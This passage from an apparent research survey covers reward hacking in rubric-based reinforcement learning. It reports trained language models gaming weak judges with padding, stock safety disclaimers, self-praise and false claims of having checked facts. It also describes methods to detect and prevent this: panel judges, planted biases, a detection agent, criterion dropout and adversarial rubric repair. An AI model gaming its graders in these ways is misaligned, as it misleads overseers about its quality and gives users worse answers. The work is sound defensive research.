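exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but didn't 25 steps earlier. Suppose the judge newly credits a Lisbon tour with including rest stops (weight 0.7) and opening hours (weight 0.3), but all three panel members say the tour gives no opening hours. The panel has unanimously rejected 0.3 of the 1.0 newly credited weight, so the rate is 30%. If one panel member had agreed that the tour gives opening hours, the rate would be zero.

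| Subject and training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Verdicts wrongly "met" before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | 10.3% | rises from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 4.8% | stays between 15% and 21% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | 19.8% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 5.5% | stays between 19% and 28% |

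By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit was for things no panel member could find in the answers. This share started at about the same level and rose about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a bigger policy didn't avoid the problem.

The weak judge's 10.3% error rate before training did little to predict this. A test before training covers only the answers the model already writes, while training reinforces whatever earns credit, deserved or not. Some of the rise could also be due to chance. A judge that is inconsistent on borderline answers gives some new credits at random, and these make up a larger share of the total once real improvement slows.

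HealthBench provides separate evidence that the policy got worse. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% on the physicians' criteria by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge scored 31.6% at step 450. The weak judge's own score kept rising almost to the end, so anyone watching only the training reward would have missed the decline.

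The panel isn't a perfect reference either. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, its members had macro F1 scores of 79% to 81%, and GPT-OSS-120B had 80%. So when the strong judge and the panel disagree, the panel isn't clearly right, and some of the 15% to 21% may be credit that the answers deserved. GPT-4o-mini scored lower than all of them, at about 75%, so the contrast between the two training judges is better supported.

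### How judges give credit by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain why the training judge went wrong in each of 53,447 cases from the four runs. A smaller model then sorted the explanations. The Lisbon examples here are illustrations:

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the tour says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Includes hourly rest stops with seating" | Stops every hour, with no mention of seats |
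| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Warns that the castle hill is steep" | "Wear comfortable shoes for the castle" |
| Accepts something on roughly the right topic | 29.4% | "Gives the tile museum's opening hours" | "Lisbon's museums keep generous hours" |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy wrote more and more answers that exploited the same weaknesses, and it doesn't seem to have found new ones.

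The largest group of errors, 32.9% of all wrong credit, comes from criteria that ask for two things when the answer has only one. Rubric writers can address this by splitting such criteria. With "hourly rest stops with seating" split in two, the judge has no half-met requirement to accept, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

*MetaRubric* (2026) describes an extreme form of the problem called vacuous credit, where a judge rewards empty assurances or generic safety advice even though the required content is absent. One such mistake can reverse what the policy learns. In the earlier group of four Lisbon tours, tour E included an invented museum and had an advantage of −0.43. Suppose it now ends with "I have checked that every place above exists", and the judge accepts this claim. Its reward rises from 0.59 to 0.90 and its advantage to 0.79, so the update makes the invented museum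 more likely. The advantage of tour B, which contains nothing invented, falls from 0.52 to 0.09.

A deletion test, like the one suggested earlier for careless raters, can catch this. If an answer keeps its credit after the supporting passage is deleted, the judge wasn't relying on that passage. *OPD Before RL* reports answers that claimed to be correct, and regrades suspicious ones with a stricter prompt. Under that prompt, the judge can't give credit for such claims alone and must quote supporting text for every content criterion it marks as met.

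### When the verdicts are right and the answer is worse

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for omissions in the rubrics by comparing the original model's answers with the trained model's, using the medical run with the strong judge. A panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without them.

They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

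| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, averaging 5,778 characters compared with 2,086. They covered more of the rubric's items but, by these ratings, were worse in other respects.

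One plausible explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. When a model sorted the 12,956 criteria for 500 of the requests, 90.2% of the weight was on including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was on avoiding something, such as a false statement. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share met rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because a sentence about consulting a doctor can be added to the end of any answer.

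This link is correlational. Nobody trained a second policy on the same rubrics with more weight on faults, which would test whether the link is causal. The Lisbon rubric also shows that balance alone isn't enough. Two of its four criteria, with 66% of the weight, reward avoiding something, but neither would penalize a tour with 14 stops.

The factual correctness ratings partly reflect answer length. The judges' scale counted errors without adjusting for length, so a longer answer got a lower rating than an equally reliable shorter one. For a given request, answers that met more "include" criteria made more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false was no higher. The trained model seems to have made more errors mostly because it said more. The extra errors still matter, because a patient who reads four false statements is worse off than one who reads two.

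The judges without the rubrics are also models, and had their own criteria. Their instructions listed the qualities in the table and told them to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is sensible but favours the shorter answers, and no person compared the two sets. On HealthBench conversations, where the trained model's answers had grown by only 1.7 times, these judges were much less critical, giving those answers an average overall rating of 4.41, compared with 4.64 for the original model's.

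*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for medical consultations, averaged over three training runs. Two judges from different model families compared the answers without a rubric, and both preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them. When a single judge scored the same answers on two sets of criteria, the scores for coverage rose with training while the scores on physicians' criteria fell. A difference between judges can't explain this, because the same judge gave both sets of scores.

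Experts in Goel and colleagues' study mostly preferred the trained model's plans, so people don't always dislike what rubric training produces. That study's length cap and general guidelines gave the reward some protection against padding, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell how much either contributed to this result.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap, that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, have it write ten answers to each of 300 requests, and then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in front of it:

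gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, because the rubric makes those answers easier to predict. Suppose the averages for the Lisbon tours are −0.80 without the rubric and −0.50 with it. The gap is −0.30, so a typical token is e^(−0.30) ≈ 74% as likely without the rubric as with it. As the policy learns to include rest stops and flat routes without being given the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

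If training starts to reward something else, the gap stops closing. In both runs with the weak judge, the gap narrowed until partway through training, then levelled off or widened again. With the strong judge, it kept closing to the end. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the score's peak. A team could therefore save regular checkpoints and keep the one where the gap was closest to zero.

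The benefit was small in these runs. Across three sizes of policy trained with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel score, while stopping when the training judge's score peaked lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The medical policy's panel score started at 0.25, peaked at 0.38 and ended around 0.36, so the late checkpoint had lost only a little of the gain from training.

The gap also can't be used to detect what the rubric omits, because it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap was still improving after judges without the rubric had come to prefer the original model.

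In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained policy a score of 0.75 when its prompt included the rubric, about twice the best score that training achieved without the rubric in the prompt. A user who can write down the criteria may therefore do better by including them in the request than by training a model.

### Planting a bias to see when training finds it

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began or which weakness in the judge caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by deliberately adding a weakness. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a specific irrelevant feature. The researchers could see both scores, so they could tell when the total was rising because of the bonus.

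They trained Qwen3-4B eight times, with four biases on each of two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated its start to the step where the bonus had clearly separated the two scores and the feature was common among high-scoring answers:

| Task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Step where hacking began |
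|---|---|---|
| Instructions, praising its own answer | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health, praising its own answer | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, a fixed three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health, a stock closing phrase | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health, warm good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions, words such as "empower" | 1.09 | 116 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good answers and in poor ones before hacking began. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good answers. Features that were more common in good answers spread early, apparently because ordinary training was already reinforcing them. Self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, took hundreds of steps longer. Six runs can't establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests that a short trial without hacking isn't enough to show that a judge will resist it in a longer run.

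After that, a trick spread faster if the model could perform it more easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B managed the three-part structure only 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time, and the structure spread most slowly.

The damage was easy to miss on a general test. Training on health questions with a clean judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On the instruction task, self-praise lowered the score on a test of precise instructions from 31.7 to 23.7, but the score on Arena-Hard, the general test, barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5.

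Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for hacking. It has access to the requests, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, identifies a possible trick, counts how often the trick appears over time, and narrows down where the count starts to rise. Across the six runs, it misestimated the starting step by an average of 20 steps and cost about five cents per run. A general-purpose coding agent using the same underlying model was off by 33 steps. A simpler monitor that read answers and reasoning at 16 fixed points cost a third of a cent and missed the hacking in three runs, with or without access to the scores.

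All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted tricks also leave obvious traces in wording or layout. A policy that learns to sound confident about wrong doses would be much harder to catch by counting phrases.

An earlier version of the agent looked at the first and last checkpoints and correctly detected that the policy was hacking, but it dated the start to step 631 instead of step 116. Human auditors could easily make the same mistake. A team that trusted the step 631 date would have kept a policy with about 500 steps of bad training.

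### Better judges, and criteria for faults

Replacing the weak judge with the strong one is the remedy with the clearest effect. It reduced wrong credit and shrank the drop in overall quality, judged without the rubrics, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even the science policy, the better of the two trained with the strong judge, won only 37.6% of comparisons with its original model.

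Price is the main obstacle to detecting when training exploits the rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a reference judge that cost 20 times as much per token as their training judge, so they could afford it only for periodic checks. Training can improve a cheaper judge, and the survey by Chen and colleagues describes AdvancedIF, which trains a dedicated judge on human verdicts.

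Even a better judge can't penalise faults the rubric doesn't mention, which is why it helps to add criteria about them. Faults are hard to foresee, so some systems write these criteria during training. Chen and colleagues describe how DR Tulu, a model for research tasks, gets new negative rules whenever its developers' system detects a new way to exploit the rubric. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) applies the idea to reward models. A language model reads groups of answers with their scores and looks for flaws in the higher-scoring ones, such as padding or formulaic openings, which then become penalties.

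In the Lisbon example, a reviewer who noticed that the top-scoring tours kept getting longer might add the criterion "Has more stops than two elderly people could visit in a day". This criterion catches only the fault it names, and the policy may develop another. When Rezaei and colleagues added an item against evasive answers, it lowered the overall score, which is a reason to test each addition.

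When the final answer can be checked, a must-pass condition is a simpler defence. *LongTraceRL* (2026) trains models to answer questions about long documents and gives rubric credit only to correct answers. When every answer could earn rubric credit, the average test score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, even though the combined training reward was higher. The model could earn credit by listing plausible names from the document without working out the answer. Most requests that need a rubric have no single correct answer, so this defence isn't available for them.

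### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no extra judging. At each training step, they leave a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria out of the reward, always keeping at least three. Within a step, they score all answers to a request on the same criteria, because otherwise one tour might get credit for rest stops while another could not. They always test with the full rubric.

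Randomly dropping criteria is meant to make a trick tied to one criterion unreliable. Suppose one answer leads the rest of its group by 1.0 point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads shrink to 0.5 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.50 for the first answer and 0.16 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on one criterion, which should slow learning from them. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition rather than an established explanation.

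They trained Qwen3-8B for 600 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded answers to new requests, using other rubrics:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, the policy trained on science had an average score late in training that was 17 points below its best checkpoint. By then its answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the length limit. Dropout reduced the decline to about 12 points. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

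Stopping training at the right time helped more than dropout. The science policy trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5, ten points above the average score late in training with half the criteria dropped. Dropout at a 50% rate raised the best scores by only 0.3 to 2.3 points, so it is most useful to a team that can't tell when to stop.

The medical gains are also uncertain. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the run without dropout averaged 23.2 and a run with 50% dropout averaged 26.2, but a second run with the same settings averaged 23.1. A difference of a point or two between single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real gain. The science gains are more convincing because they appeared at both dropout rates and in all three model sizes.

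Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If "clear" and "easy to follow" reward the same thing, dropping each with a 50% chance removes both only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. It beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is the least reliable, because it relies on the weaker of the two 4B runs, and the earlier pair of runs favoured ordinary dropout.

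Randomly dropping criteria would leave a must-pass condition such as "Names no place that does not exist" out of the reward as often as any other criterion. A team could exempt its must-pass conditions and randomly drop only the others, which seems sensible, though nobody has tested it.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Another option is to find the loopholes before the policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that repairs each rubric in a cycle of attack and revision. An attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the user, and explains what is wrong with it. A quality judge that can't see the rubric checks whether the fault is real and serious. If it is, a repair model revises the criteria. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses credit and a reviewer model approves the new wording.

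In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds another check. For the Lisbon rubric, the attacker might submit the tour that ends at ten at night.

Roy and colleagues similarly rewrote shared criteria that had fooled a judge, but RubricArmor rewrites criteria separately for every request. It runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change. On nine sets of preference pairs, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written straight from the request and 74.0% for the strongest rival method, from *Chasing the Tail*.

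The gain depended on the attacker writing deliberately bad answers. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric without trying to make them bad. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one set of tests, so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

The researchers then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 32.4% for the best other method. It also raised the model's average score on the hard part of HealthBench from 28.9 to 32.2, compared with 30.8 for the best other method.

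The evidence about reward hacking is only indirect, because the researchers didn't measure how much undeserved credit the policies earned during training. They measured that the policies did better on tests that correct for length or use criteria the policies hadn't trained on. The same model also acts as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a fault it doesn't detect will get past all four steps. The method needs several model calls per rubric, but only once, before training.

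### A monitoring routine

Before training starts, a team should set aside a few hundred requests with fixed, complete rubrics, save the original model's answers to them, and choose reference judges from a different model family than the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the training judge's family detected less of the damage. People should also check the reference judges' verdicts, as they would any other model judge's.

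Every 25 to 50 steps, the team can then grade new answers to the same requests with both the training judge and the reference judges, and calculate the exploitation rate. It should also have judges compare the new answers with the original model's, without the rubric. The combination of results points to the cause:

| Training judge's score | Reference judges' score | Preference without the rubric | Likely cause and response |
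|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Trained model | Real improvement, so continue |
| Rises | Flat or falling | Either | Wrong credit, so return to the best checkpoint and improve the judge or split the criteria |
| Rises | Rises | Original model | An omission in the rubric, so add penalties or a length limit |
| Flat, near the maximum | Flat | Either | A used-up rubric, so write harder criteria or stop |

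The last pattern is common. In one run in *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of requests by step 600.

A total score can hide problems with individual criteria, so it's worth plotting groups of criteria separately, along with answer length. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) describes how the total can keep rising while the qualities within a rubric diverge. If completeness rises while correctness falls, separate plots let the team act before the problem appears in the total.

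The cost of monitoring is manageable. The medical runs in Mahmoud and colleagues' study needed about a million calls to the training judge, with 16 answers to each of 12,519 requests in each of five rounds. Three reference judges, each grading 300 answers at 19 checkpoints, make about 17,000 calls, or 1.7% of that number. If each reference call costs 20 times as much as a training call, monitoring adds about a third to the cost of judging. Grading answers to 100 requests every 50 steps would cut that to about 6%, but the results would be noisier.

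Someone also has to read the answers, because nobody can count a trick before noticing it. The most useful to read are the highest-scoring answers and those with newly credited criteria. When a reader suspects a trick, such as tours that all end with "every place above has been checked", the next step is to count it at widely spaced checkpoints, find where the count starts to rise, and read closely around that point. The deletion test then shows whether the judge gives credit for it.

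Before releasing the model, the team should show people pairs of answers from the original and trained models, in random order and without the rubric. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, which is small enough to detect a preference as large as the 78.4% that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The best people to ask are those who make such requests themselves, since they would notice problems like a tour that ends at ten at night.
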